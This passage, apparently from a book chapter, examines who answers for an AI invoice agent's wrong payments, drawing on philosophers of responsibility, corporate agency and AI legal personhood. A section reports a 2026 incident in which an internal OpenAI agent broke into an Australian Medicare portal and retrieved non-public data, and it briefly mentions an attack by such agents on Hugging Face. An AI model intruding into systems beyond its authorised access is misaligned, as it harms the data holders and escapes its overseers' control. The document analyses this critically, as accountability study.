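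Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, analyze statements of the form "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O". Drawing on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, they separate causal responsibility, role responsibility, legal liability and moral responsibility. They divide moral responsibility into authorship of an event, which makes it reasonable to ask a person for her reasons, and blameworthiness for it. Authorship corresponds roughly to answerability, the duty to explain what happened and why to those entitled to ask. The table applies these five senses to the forged invoice.

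| Sense | When it applies | Who it points to |
|---|---|---|
| Causal responsibility | The party was one of the causes | The forger, the agent, the developer, the finance manager and the executive |
| Role responsibility | The party had a task or duty that bears on the event | The agent (a task only), the developer, the finance manager and the executive |
| Answerability | The party could have chosen otherwise and could reasonably have foreseen what might follow | The forger for the theft, the finance manager and the executive for taking the risk, and perhaps the developer for the design of the check |
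| Blameworthiness | The party is answerable and also fell short of a moral duty or an expected standard of care | The forger, and apparently nobody else |
| Liability | The law requires the party to pay, repair the harm or accept punishment | The forger, and the firm, which still owes the supplier 3,000 euros |

Causal responsibility is the easiest kind to acquire, because a cause doesn't have to be the main cause. Porter and colleagues suggest a test from legal theory, under which something is a cause if it is a necessary part of a set of conditions that together were enough to produce the result. The finance manager's threshold passes this test, because the agent would have asked the clerk if the manager had set it at 0.995.

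Porter and colleagues argue that causing a harm is only one condition of deserving blame for it, so investigators can look for causes without accusing anyone. They are responding to guidance from NHS England, which oversees England's public health service, that tells investigators of patient safety incidents not to use the word "cause". People often hear the word as an accusation.

A party can be liable for a harm it didn't cause. Porter and colleagues list causing the harm as a condition, but *What's my role?* (2024), which applies their scheme to safety-critical AI, notes that a party can be vicariously responsible without having contributed to the harm. Employers, for instance, can be liable for what their employees do.

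Role responsibility covers tasks, moral duties and legal duties. Porter and colleagues hold that an AI system can have only tasks, so the agent failed at its task of paying the supplier but did not breach a duty. They also propose that a role given to a person should be clear, suited to its setting, achievable and free of conflict with the person's other duties. The clerk's role was to review the invoices the agent sent her. If her job description had made her responsible for every payment, including the ones she never saw, her role would not have been achievable.

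A person may also be answerable for one part of what went wrong but not another. Porter and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary crewless ship that loses its link to the operator on shore and switches to autonomous mode. Its cameras are caked with salt, the software fails to identify another vessel in time, and several sailors die in the collision. The operator isn't answerable for failing to steer the ship away, because he couldn't do so with the link down. If he could have warned the other crew and didn't, he may be answerable for that. The shipowner may be answerable for the dirty cameras. Similarly, the finance manager might be answerable for the threshold even if he isn't answerable for the payment.

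### The argument for a responsibility gap

The forger deserves blame for the theft. It is less clear whether anyone deserves blame for the firm's part, which was to send 3,000 euros to a stranger. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) makes the best-known argument that nobody does. He starts from the usual rule that the operator is responsible for the consequences when a machine behaves as its manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible when it doesn't. The manual gives the operator control by telling her what to expect.

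Matthias argues that this rule breaks down for machines that learn. In one of his examples, an elevator that adapts to the traffic in its building leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the elevator had changed its own settings since its installation. Nor could the designers have eliminated such errors, since the elevator has to make some in order to learn. In outline, the argument is:

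1. A person deserves blame for an act only if she had enough control over it and knew enough about it.
2. When a learning machine acts by itself, nobody has enough control over that act or knows enough about it.
3. The machine does not deserve blame either.
4. Therefore, nobody deserves blame for the act.

Premise 3 is fairly uncontroversial for today's systems. Porter and colleagues accept it on the ground that an AI system cannot choose not to act as it does. Most critics dispute premise 2 or deny that the conclusion is a problem.

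Even if an invoice agent doesn't keep learning while it works, premise 2 could still be true of it. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) argues that gaps can also arise with systems that don't learn. A system's reasoning may be too opaque for anyone to follow, or so many people and organizations may contribute to an outcome that none of them could have predicted or prevented it.

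A responsibility gap exists only if nobody is responsible and there is reason to think that someone should be. Nobody deserves blame for a landslide, for example, but few people find that troubling. Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, therefore defines a gap as a case in which nobody is responsible for what a machine did, but a person who had done the same thing would be.

By this test, the forged invoice leaves no gap in blame, because a human clerk who followed the same procedure and copied the account number from the data would have made an excusable mistake. An invoice dated 31 February fits Matthias's argument better. A clerk who paid it would have been careless, but the agent might pay it with an estimate of 0.99, and the developer might never have seen the agent miss an impossible date.

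If Matthias is right, even a perfect investigation would find nobody to blame. So a gap in this sense is different from ambiguity about who is responsible, which an investigation could clear up. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) lists an "accountability gap" among six recurring risks of working with AI, by which it means ambiguity about who is responsible for AI's errors.

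### Control over the deployment

Himmelreich rejects the claim in premise 2 that nobody has enough control. He imagines a commander who orders an autonomous drone to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets. The drone bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, although nobody ordered that attack. In Himmelreich's account, a person controls an outcome if there is an order she can give that meets two conditions:

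- If she gives the order, the outcome occurs in all relevantly similar situations.
- If she does not give it, the outcome occurs in none of them.

The commander controls whether a drone that may bomb someone is in the field, but not whether it bombs these particular soldiers, because in a similar situation it might have bombed another target or none. Likewise, the finance manager controls whether the agent works under a threshold that will let some bad invoices through, but not whether it pays this forged invoice, because a slightly different scan might have pushed the estimate below the threshold.

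The commander's control is weak because the outcome under that control includes the possibility that the drone bombs nobody. This control amounts to little more than the decision to send the drone. Himmelreich argues that it is enough for responsibility, using the example of a killer who starts a machine that kills one of two victims at random. The killer can't control which victim dies, but nobody would excuse him for that reason.

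But unlike the killer, who wants somebody to die, the finance manager wants every payment to be correct. In a closer case from Himmelreich, the head of a mountain rescue team sends rangers to save an injured climber, knowing that the attempt is dangerous, and the climber and one ranger die. She has to answer for taking the risk, but whether she deserves blame depends on such things as the evidence she had and whether she was reckless.

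The supplier may find this unsatisfying, because it wants someone to be responsible for its own missing 3,000 euros, not for a general risk. Himmelreich accepts that the commander is responsible only for the risk, but others disagree. According to tracing theories, a person can be responsible for something beyond her control if it results from an earlier act that she did control. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash, but he chose to drink before driving. On such a theory, the finance manager could be responsible for the payment itself. In practice the difference seems small, since either way he has to explain the same decision.

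### Foreseeing the kind of error

Himmelreich's argument is about control, but he grants that responsibility also requires knowledge. Whether anyone knew enough depends largely on how we describe the error. The finance manager knew that the agent would make some wrong payments, and he could have guessed that some of the money would go to forgers. He did not know that a forger would change the account number in the data without changing the page. Almost no one who deploys an AI system can plead ignorance if foreseeing "a wrong payment" is enough, but almost everyone can if they must foresee the exact trick.

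Porter and colleagues ask whether a person could reasonably have foreseen the consequences, which leaves open how much detail she had to foresee. A sensible answer is enough to take a precaution. The developer could have stopped this payment without predicting the forger's plan, just by realizing that the two account numbers in an invoice might differ and having the software compare them.

Whether the developer should have thought of this depends on what a careful developer knew at the time. If a trade journal had described the trick a year earlier, somebody probably neglected a duty, and premise 2 is false for this payment. So somebody may deserve blame even if everyone followed the procedure, because the procedure itself may have been careless.

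The same reasoning weakens the example of the invoice dated 31 February. A few lines of ordinary software can reject impossible dates. The finance manager may not know which odd mistakes the agent will make, but if he knows it makes some, he has a reason to install basic checks.

This reply doesn't work for every error. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite the legal scholar Ryan Calo, who points out that AI can behave in ways that don't fit the law's usual assumptions about what people can foresee. They also describe a self-driving car whose behavior depends on the driver, the carmaker, two software companies, data from other drivers and several public agencies. After a crash that somebody could in principle have avoided, each party may have a legitimate excuse. Premise 2 seems to hold in such cases, although Santoni de Sio and Mecacci note that large bureaucracies produced similar cases long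 before AI.

### Blameless accidents

If the investigation finds that nobody could reasonably have done more, nobody at the firm or the developer deserves blame for the payment. That doesn't mean something is wrong with morality. Matthias himself describes a NASA technician who remotely steers a vehicle on Mars and loses it in a hole because of a sandstorm and a 20-minute signal delay. Nobody is responsible, and society bears the cost, as it does for other accidents through taxes and insurance. He worries that learning machines will greatly increase the number of such harms, and that people will not accept this as just.

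Santoni de Sio and Mecacci attribute a more relaxed view to the philosophers Simpson and Müller. Bridges sometimes collapse even though the engineers took all reasonable precautions, and society accepts this. Simpson and Müller would accept blameless accidents with AI too, provided the technology reduces the overall risk and the risk to each person is as low as is technically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps in blame are acceptable, but object that this view assumes we already know what counts as reasonable care with AI. People still disagree about that, whereas engineers have established standards for bridges.

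The cost rule does not supply the missing standard, because it minimizes the firm's own expected cost. If the firm sets L at 3,000 euros, the rule leaves out what six weeks without payment may do to a small supplier. The firm could therefore apply the rule perfectly and still expose the supplier to more risk than Simpson and Müller would allow.

Even a blameless accident can leave someone with a duty to repair the damage. Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, writing about medical AI whose reasoning nobody can inspect, propose that the people involved voluntarily take on some responsibility for harms even if they are not to blame. The firm could do this by paying the supplier at once, covering its overdraft charges, apologizing and correcting the check. But the proposal relies on volunteers, and whoever would have to pay the most has the strongest reason not to come forward.

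Some philosophers accept that these gaps exist but see little reason for concern. *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)* distinguishes these philosophers from those who doubt the gaps exist and those who consider them a serious problem. Danaher (2022) goes further in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, arguing that people should sometimes welcome a gap. A choice is tragic when every option sacrifices something important, and whoever makes it carries a heavy burden. Delegating such a choice to a machine can spare people that burden, but only if they don't then look for somebody to blame for the result.

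A firm would face a tragic choice if it had enough cash to pay only one of two small suppliers, and either might go bankrupt without the money. The forged invoice involved no such choice, since paying the right account would have hurt only the forger. Letting the agent choose between the suppliers might spare the finance manager some anguish, but somebody still has to tell the agent what to consider, and the supplier that goes bankrupt may reasonably want an explanation from that person. Danaher's argument therefore seems to support giving up blame more strongly than giving up explanations.

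### One gap or four

Philosophers who divide responsibility into kinds disagree on whether AI leaves a gap. Tigard (2020) rejects the idea in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*. He distinguishes attributing an act to someone, demanding answers and holding someone accountable. If these are separate practices, the supplier can still demand an explanation when there is nobody to blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci conclude that there are at least four gaps.

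| Gap | What is missing | An example with the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | A person who deserves blame for the harm | Nobody could reasonably have predicted or prevented the payment |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their actions to one another | The clerk can tell the supplier only that the system approved the payment |
| Public accountability | A public body's explanation of its actions to a public forum | A city uses the agent but cannot explain its errors, because the developer keeps the software secret |
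| Active responsibility | People who know that they should prevent harm and are able and motivated to do so | The developer's engineers care about accuracy but never think about unpaid suppliers |

Matthias's argument concerns only the culpability gap. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think this gap matters because people who can always avoid blame have less reason to be careful, victims may go without compensation, and an angry public may look for a scapegoat. Insurance could compensate the victims, but the clerk would still have no explanation to give the supplier.

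Some of the other gaps have non-technical causes. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci illustrate the loss of public accountability with Virginia Eubanks's account of private contractors that ran welfare systems for some US states and could not or would not say why the systems had made mistakes. A more transparent algorithm would not help if the contractor refused to show it to anyone. An organization can prevent some of these gaps before deployment, for example with a contract that requires the developer to explain errors.

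### What a threshold changes

Matthias's argument relies on people being unable to predict what a machine will do. But anyone who sets a threshold using calibrated estimates has made a kind of prediction. If the agent pays invoices when it puts the probability that the payment is correct at 0.99, about one in a hundred of those payments will be wrong. If it makes 1,000 such payments a year and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong payment is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99 percent. The finance manager can be practically certain that the agent will pay some invoice wrongly, even though any particular payment has only a 1 percent chance of being wrong.

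Matthias anticipates this objection in a footnote. He says that knowing 97 percent of elevators run within 1 percent of their best performance does not guarantee that a given elevator will make no errors, so it doesn't help to decide who is responsible. He is right that no one can use the figure to predict which elevator or invoice will go wrong. But the finance manager didn't need to know that to decide whether the risk was worth taking.

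Matthias gives the example of a system for diagnosing lung cancer that almost never misses a cancer, because its programmer accepted more false alarms in exchange. He argues that nobody can justly hold the programmer responsible for a false alarm, since the programmer did the best he could and the system's limits were known. That may clear the programmer of blame, but a patient who is wrongly told she has cancer can still ask why he chose that trade-off, and he should be able to tell her.

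The finance manager likewise owes the supplier an explanation, and the firm has good reason to repair the harm. When the agent acts alone, the expected loss on each of these invoices is 30 euros. Asking the clerk would cost an average of 80 euros, 20 for her time and 60 for her own errors. The firm therefore saves an average of 50 euros per invoice, or 50,000 euros on 1,000 of them, while the supplier gains nothing and bears a small risk of a long wait. Since the firm knows roughly how many payments will go wrong, it can set aside money to compensate suppliers quickly.

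The accepted error rate doesn't show that the finance manager deserves blame. The clerk gets about 2 in 100 invoices wrong and the agent only 1 in 100, so if he had sent all 1,000 to the clerk, the firm would have made about twice as many wrong payments. She would probably have caught this forgery, but it would be odd to blame him for that reason when he chose the policy with fewer errors.

He would deserve blame if he had been careless in setting or monitoring the threshold, for example by relying on estimates he had reason to distrust, leaving the suppliers' losses out of the calculation although he knew about them, or ignoring signs that the agent was making three errors in a hundred instead of one. He could be guilty of this even in a year when no supplier lost money.

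The finance manager can use the threshold to explain why he let the agent pay invoices it rated at 0.99, but he may not be able to explain why it gave this invoice that rating. To answer the supplier fully, he needs records of what the agent read and which checks it ran.

A firm that avoids calculating its AI agent's error rate so that it can claim ignorance when the agent fails has a poor excuse, and it may deserve blame for choosing not to look. Anyone who puts an AI system in charge of other people's money knows that it will sometimes be wrong, and could find out roughly how often by checking a sample of its work.

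## Whether organizations and AI agents can themselves be responsible

Blaming a firm for choosing not to look assumes that the firm itself, and not just the people who work there, can make choices and deserve blame for them. The philosopher Philip Pettit defends this assumption in *Responsibility Incorporated* (2007). If he is right, a firm can be at fault for a careless threshold even when none of its managers is. His conditions for responsibility don't require being human, so philosophers have also applied them to AI.

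### Pettit's three conditions

Pettit holds that a person or organization is fit to bear responsibility for a choice if three things are true:

- It faces a significant choice, meaning one between options that are better or worse, right or wrong.
- It can judge those options, which takes both understanding and access to the evidence.
- It has enough control to choose on the basis of that judgment.

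The second and third conditions can fail completely or in part. A small child who presses "pay" on a parent's laptop can't judge the options at all, and so is exempt from blame. A clerk who approves a forgery while running a high fever can judge her options only poorly, which gives her an excuse.

A firm makes a significant choice when it decides how much risk its suppliers will bear. It can gather test results, weigh them in a meeting, and have its staff carry out the decision. It is unclear whether the judgment and the control belong to the firm or only to the people in the meeting.

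### A vote that most members would reject

Pettit uses a puzzle about voting to argue that they belong to the firm. Suppose three directors must decide whether the invoice agent may pay new suppliers without asking. They agree to allow this if and only if the agent is accurate enough with new suppliers and the firm could recover a wrong payment.

| | Is the agent accurate enough? | Could the firm recover the money? | May the agent pay alone? |
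|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the directors vote on all three questions, the firm contradicts itself. By majority vote, it accepts both reasons for letting the agent pay and agrees that they are enough, but still refuses. An auditor would find nothing in the minutes to support the refusal. The directors can avoid this by voting only on the two reasons and accepting the conclusion that follows. The firm then lets the agent pay alone, although two of the three directors think it shouldn't.

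With a third requirement, such as having enough reviewers to check a sample of payments, the firm can approve a policy that all three directors oppose. This happens if each director doubts a different requirement, because each requirement then passes by two votes to one.

A group that wants consistent judgments therefore can't adopt the majority view on every question. *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) cites mathematical results showing more generally that a rational group's view on an issue will not always be a function of its members' views on that issue. The puzzle shows that a firm's judgment can differ from its members' judgments. It is weaker evidence that the members escape responsibility, since the directors chose the voting procedure and could have reopened the question when they saw the outcome.

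### The individualist objection

An individualist would say that a firm acts only when someone in it acts. On this view, the people who act can already bear responsibility, so blaming the firm either is shorthand for blaming them or counts the same fault twice.

Pettit answers with an analogy. If someone boils water in a sealed flask until it breaks, one particular molecule may have cracked the glass, but the boiling made it almost certain that some molecule would. Likewise, a firm with sloppy procedures makes it almost certain that some clerk will send a wrong payment. The clerk controls her own act and the firm controls its procedures, and neither kind of control excludes the other.

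List adds that members who contribute to what a group does are responsible for it only if they carried out the act knowingly and freely, authorized it, or designed the organization that produced it. He doubts that the responsibility of all these people will always add up to what the harm seems to call for. His example, taken from Pettit, is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, but the courts never held anyone responsible to a degree that seemed adequate.

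The ferry case is less decisive than it looks because it relies on an intuition about how much responsibility there should be. An individualist can reply that there is no fixed amount of responsibility for courts to assign, or that the courts were too lenient with the managers.

Other critics accept that companies meet Pettit's conditions but see no practical use in blaming them. A fine may hurt shareholders and employees who did nothing wrong. A law could instead require the people best placed to change a company's procedures to change them, and punish those who don't. Pettit worries that if only individuals were held responsible, people would have an incentive to organize their work so that no individual was clearly at fault.

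The two approaches can coexist, and the supplier waiting for its 3,000 euros has some practical reasons to hold the firm responsible. The finance manager who set the threshold may have changed jobs by the time the supplier complains, but the firm still has the records, the money and the power to change the threshold.

### The same conditions applied to an AI agent

List argues that anyone who accepts that organizations can be responsible should take seriously the possibility that some AI systems could be too. In his account, an agent represents how things are, has goals, and can act on both. A firm does this through people and an AI system does it through electronics, and he describes organized groups as AI systems that run on social hardware.

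List tentatively concludes that AI systems might qualify as responsible agents under certain conditions. He doesn't think the fact that people build and operate them settles the matter, just as parents don't remain responsible for what their grown children do. If anything, the individualist objection is weaker for AI systems than for firms, because a firm's actions consist of its members' actions, while a developer only causes an AI system to be the way it is. List also rejects the idea that unpredictability alone excuses a manufacturer or operator.

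The table applies Pettit's conditions to the firm and its invoice agent, followed by three practical requirements for holding someone responsible.

| Requirement | The firm | The invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Faces a significant choice | Yes | Yes, if selecting an action counts as choosing |
| Can judge the options | Yes, through its staff and procedures | Disputed |
| Can act on that judgment | Yes, through its staff | Disputed, and unreliable at best |
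| Has assets to pay for harm | Yes | No |
| Has standing to answer for what happened | Yes, through a representative | No, although it can generate an explanation |
| Changes its behavior in response to sanctions | Usually, because people in it want to avoid them | No |

An agent built on a language model can write that paying an unverified account would be wrong, and it can give good reasons. Some philosophers would count this as judgment if the system used those reasons consistently. Others think that judgment takes understanding or concern, which a fluent answer doesn't prove. Defenders of corporate responsibility can't easily require AI to have feelings, since a firm has none of its own. But they can point out that a firm draws on members who understand what a bankruptcy is like, and the invoice agent has no such members.

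An experiment by DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju provides some evidence about control. Telling one model how much worse an error was than a question barely improved its choices about when to ask, but training did improve them. An agent can therefore be given the relevant consideration and fail to act on it, although this kind of control is a matter of degree, and a developer can improve it. But the experiment didn't test moral judgment.

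The practical obstacles to holding the agent responsible are clearer. The agent has no money of its own to pay the supplier. It can explain why it paid the forger, but the explanation may not describe what actually led to the payment, and it doesn't commit the firm to anything. The agent also wouldn't work harder to avoid a fine. The developer could retrain it to pay fewer forgeries, but that would be a repair, which doesn't require deciding that the agent deserved it.

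List proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if developers have engineered it to function as a moral agent, or if some arrangement transfers liability for its actions to someone else. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a published reply, objects that the first option is too demanding, because it is technically difficult and there are other ways to check an AI system's quality. It adds that a transfer arrangement can plausibly fill a responsibility gap only if there is an independent reason to hold the group responsible.

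The second objection applies to blame more than to money. If the developer signs a contract to cover wrong payments, the supplier knows who will pay, but the contract doesn't make the developer blameworthy for an error it could not have prevented. To hold the developer or the firm responsible for that error, we need a reason based on its own conduct.

### Legal personhood for AI

A legal person can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. This status is separate from moral responsibility. A newborn is a legal person but isn't responsible for anything, so a legislature could make an AI agent a legal person without settling any of the disputes about judgment and control.

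The case for making AI systems legal persons begins with the corporation, which is already a legal person despite having no body or consciousness. List tentatively defends limited rights and legal personhood for some AI systems on this model, but he considers a claim to fuller moral status very hypothetical unless such systems become conscious. Personhood could also help a victim who can't tell which of five companies caused an error, because she could sue the AI agent itself. The law might require each agent to hold a fund or an insurance policy to pay such claims.

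If an AI agent were a legal person with its own fund for compensating victims, somebody would have to put money into that fund. If the firm that deploys the agent must do so, the law could instead require the firm to compensate victims directly or buy insurance, without creating a new legal person. If the fund is too small, personhood could make victims worse off, because a firm could assign its riskiest work to an agent that holds only 1,000 euros and treat any larger loss as the agent's debt. Firms can also use corporations to limit their losses in this way, but a corporation has directors whom a court can question and who may lose their jobs.

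It would also be hard to decide which entity is the legal person. The 200 agents in the earlier example may all run on one model. A developer can copy an agent, merge its memory with another's or replace the model inside it. If the agent that paid the forger no longer exists in the same form, a court would need a rule to decide which agent inherits its debts. Corporate law has rules for mergers and successors, so a similar rule for agents may be possible, but personhood could not help a victim until one existed.

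In *Agentic AI at Scale*, a 2025 expert panel from MIT Sloan Management Review, Yan Chow of the software company Automation Anywhere notes that AI can't be sued, imprisoned or held liable as people and corporations can, because it lacks legal personhood. Chow's point describes the law but isn't an argument against changing it. Another panelist, Amit Shah, makes that argument. He thinks an organization deploying agents must be able to say who is responsible if something goes wrong, and that "true governance starts with a name, not a framework". If a firm could name an AI agent as the responsible party, it could easily avoid naming anyone else.

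### Duties that an AI agent can carry out

A firm can still give the agent duties in the sense of assigned tasks. The firm remains answerable for whether it chose the right tasks and for what happens when the agent fails at one.

| Duty | What the invoice agent does | What the firm answers for |
|---|---|---|
| Log | Records what it read, which checks it ran and where it sent the money | Whether the record is complete and whether anyone reads it |
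| Identify itself | Tells suppliers that they are dealing with an AI agent and whom it acts for | Whether a supplier can reach a person with authority |
| Stop | Halts when someone suspends it or revokes its mandate | Whether the stop works even if the agent ignores the instruction |
| Escalate | Sends a change of bank account to the clerk | Whether the rule covers the right cases and the clerk has time for them |

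These duties are most useful when the firm doesn't rely on the agent alone to perform them. An agent that misread an invoice may log the same misreading, so the payment software should keep its own record of each transfer.

Under Ferreira's rule, while someone holds a mandate over an agent, that mandate makes the principal, on whose behalf the agent acts, answerable for its behavior. If nobody holds a mandate, the agent's current owner is responsible. He therefore wants every agent to have an identifiable owner who can actually shut it down. He also wants the record to show when an agent chose not to act, which matters if a supplier goes unpaid because the agent decided to wait.

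Ben Dias, chief AI scientist at the airline group IAG, tells MIT Sloan Management Review that managers already delegate to people whose decisions they can't fully predict, and remain accountable through clear boundaries and monitoring. The comparison supports keeping the firm answerable. But delegating to an agent, unlike delegating to a clerk, doesn't add a second person who can explain their actions and take some of the blame, so when agents replace clerks, the remaining people and the firm have more to answer for.

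### Who owns the residual risk

Some wrong payments will happen even if every safeguard works as intended. There is a reasonable argument that the organization that sets the threshold owns this residual risk, meaning that it must answer for the harm and see that someone repairs it:

1. The organization chose to let the agent act alone and chose the threshold, and it could have chosen otherwise.
2. It benefits from that choice, mainly by saving its reviewers' time.
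3. It can reduce the expected harm, for example by tightening the threshold, adding a check or stopping the agent.
4. Whoever chooses to expose others to a risk for its own benefit, and could reduce that risk, should answer for the harm that results and make sure that the victims don't bear the cost.
5. Therefore, the organization owns the residual risk.

None of the first three premises would be enough alone. A customer who gets lower prices benefits from the agent but doesn't owe the unpaid supplier anything. A regulator could reduce the harm by banning such agents, but it doesn't owe the supplier anything either. The firm differs from both because all three premises apply to it.

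A critic might challenge the first premise when a small firm buys a finished product whose threshold it can't change. The developer set that threshold, so the argument applies mostly to the developer, although the firm still chose to use the product and decided which invoices to give it. The second premise is also open to question, because suppliers may benefit from an agent that pays faster. But they didn't agree to accept a small chance of waiting six weeks in return for faster payment, so their benefit doesn't cancel the firm's duty.

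People are most likely to reject the fourth premise. Someone who thinks that only fault creates a duty to repair will say that the firm owes nothing extra if it took reasonable care. The reply is that the firm decided in advance how many errors to accept, and it would be unfair for it to keep the savings and leave the errors to whoever happened to receive them. This doesn't make the firm blameworthy, because a firm can be responsible for a risk that it was right to take.

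### Hidden defects

The argument is less convincing for a defect that only the developer could find. Suppose the developer's latest update makes the agent skip its check for changed bank accounts whenever an invoice arrives in one rare file format. The developer could discover this from its own code and test results, but the firm has access to neither. A forger notices the defect first and, in one afternoon, sends 30 forged invoices for 4,000 euros each in the names of different suppliers. The agent pays all 120,000 euros into his account.

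The firm still benefited from the agent. But it didn't choose this risk, because the error rate it relied on assumed a working check, and it couldn't remove a defect it had no way to see. The risk also wasn't residual, because residual risk is what remains when the safeguards work as intended, and here one of them didn't. The developer should therefore answer for the defect.

The firm may still have to answer for the size of the loss. It could have limited what its agents pay into any one account to 20,000 euros a day without knowing anything about file formats. The forger would then have received 20,000 euros instead of 120,000. The firm is answerable for the missing limit and so for the extra 100,000 euros, and the developer is answerable for the defect and so for the whole loss. These amounts overlap because two parties can be answerable for the same harm.

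Responsibility can depend on what the developer and the firm each know. If the firm keeps the agent running after the developer warns it of the defect, it has chosen the risk. If the developer knew about the defect and kept quiet, the firm agreed to the deployment on false information, and the developer bears more of the responsibility. If the firm could have seen the test results by asking, it can't fairly claim that only the developer could have found the problem.

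The suppliers deal with the firm and may not know who the developer is, so it would be sensible for the firm to pay them first and then pursue the developer for its share.

### The Medicare portal

An incident in Australia in 2026 shows what it takes for an organization to answer for an AI agent. An internal OpenAI agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system, and retrieved both public and non-public data. The dates come from government documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), and from reports of a parliamentary hearing.

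| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the access | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
| 6 October | OpenAI's chief strategy officer appears before parliament | 109 |

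OpenAI said in its email that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. In its review, the company found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials.

For up to 54 of the 83 days before the email, OpenAI seems not to have known about the access, so it has to explain why its monitoring missed the access. For at least the last 29 days, its security team knew but the company had not told the Australian government, so it has to explain why it waited. The second period is harder to excuse. OpenAI then met Pettit's three conditions for responsibility, since it faced a significant choice, had much of the relevant evidence and could have sent an email on any day. The company met these conditions even if no single employee decided to wait for a month.

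At the hearing, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologized and called the response "not good enough", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). He said the company had delayed contacting those affected because it wanted to understand more of the facts first, Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he said the company had written to a technical inbox instead of to ministers because staff saw the incident as "a technical situation" and looked for technical counterparts.

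The email went to an inbox that Services Australia used for security tips from the public, and nobody there noticed it for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office didn't learn of the incident until nine days after the email. The government caused some of that later delay, but an organization that has to explain a serious incident should make sure that somebody with authority has received its message.

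Kwon also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the access if OpenAI hadn't written. The supplier in the forged-invoice case could demand an explanation because it knew that its money was missing, but Services Australia knew of nothing to complain about. When only the organization running the agent has the evidence, its duty to explain has to include a duty to report what happened without being asked.

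The case also shows that keeping logs doesn't ensure that a problem is noticed promptly. OpenAI found the access by reviewing records of billions of agent runs, after its agents' attack on Hugging Face prompted it to look. The records made the later explanation possible, but they didn't alert anyone in June. Kwon told parliament that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training tests, with an alarm for unauthorized internet activity. KBC reports that this allowed the company to tell the government of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. The quick disclosure is better evidence of change than the apology, although the information comes from OpenAI and concerns a single incident.

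Until now, much of this has depended on OpenAI's willingness to cooperate. According to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic acknowledged that they choose whether to notify, and both would welcome a law requiring it. In November the government accepted a review's recommendation to make such reports mandatory. OpenAI is unlikely to face a penalty. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent broke no current law, and that the police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. So far, OpenAI could be answerable to the Australian public without being legally liable to it.

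OpenAI both developed and deployed the agent. It built the model, gave it the task, decided which safeguards to leave out and held the records, so it couldn't blame a hidden defect in a supplier's product or a threshold carelessly set by a customer. If a research firm had run the same agent, the firm would have known what it had asked for and OpenAI would have known how the model worked. Services Australia might then have needed answers from both, and each could have delayed writing to it until the other had done so.

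## How responsibility is divided among the people in an organization

Employees of a single company can wait for each other to act in the same way. At the firm with the invoice agent, the clerk may assume the finance manager knows how rushed she is, while he assumes she would complain if it mattered. Both may think the engineers are watching the error rate. After a bad payment, all of them can honestly say they thought the problem was someone else's responsibility.

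### What each person can know and change

Suppose that, in the group with 200 agents, a risk analyst now calculates the thresholds that the finance manager approves, and an engineer on the group's staff connects the agents to the payment software. At least five people then make decisions that affect whether a wrong payment goes out: the analyst, the engineer, the executive, the reviewer, and the finance manager, who owns the process.

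| Role | Can know | Can change |
|---|---|---|
| Executive | The business case, the developer's test results, total losses | The budget, the number of staff, the outer limits of the mandate |
| Process owner (finance manager) | The number of escalations, the reviewers' hours, their scores on planted errors | The threshold in force, the reviewers' duties, whether the process runs at all |
| Threshold setter (risk analyst) | The evidence behind the estimates of p, q, c and L | The figure she recommends and the warnings she attaches to it |
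| Reviewer | The case in front of her and how long she has for it | The outcome of that case |
| Engineer | Each agent's permissions and what the logs record | Permissions, automatic checks and alarms |

It is unfair to ask someone to explain why she didn't do something she couldn't have done. In an organization, this is usually because she wasn't allowed to, didn't know she should, or didn't have time. This suggests that each person answers for the decisions she had the authority, information and time to make differently. She owes an explanation for those decisions, and deserves blame only if the explanation is a bad one.

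The test needs some qualifications, or people could escape it too easily. Information has to include what someone could have found out with reasonable effort, such as the scores on planted errors. A lack of time doesn't excuse the person who caused it. People who can't change something can often warn somebody who can. The analyst can't hire reviewers, for example, but she can write next to her threshold that it assumes 2.4 minutes per case.

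### The reviewer with 48 seconds

Suppose the agents escalate 1,200 cases a day, which leaves the two reviewers 48 seconds for each. One case is a forged letter asking to change a supplier's bank account, and only a call to the supplier would expose it. The clerk approves the change, and the group sends the forger 40,000 euros before the supplier complains.

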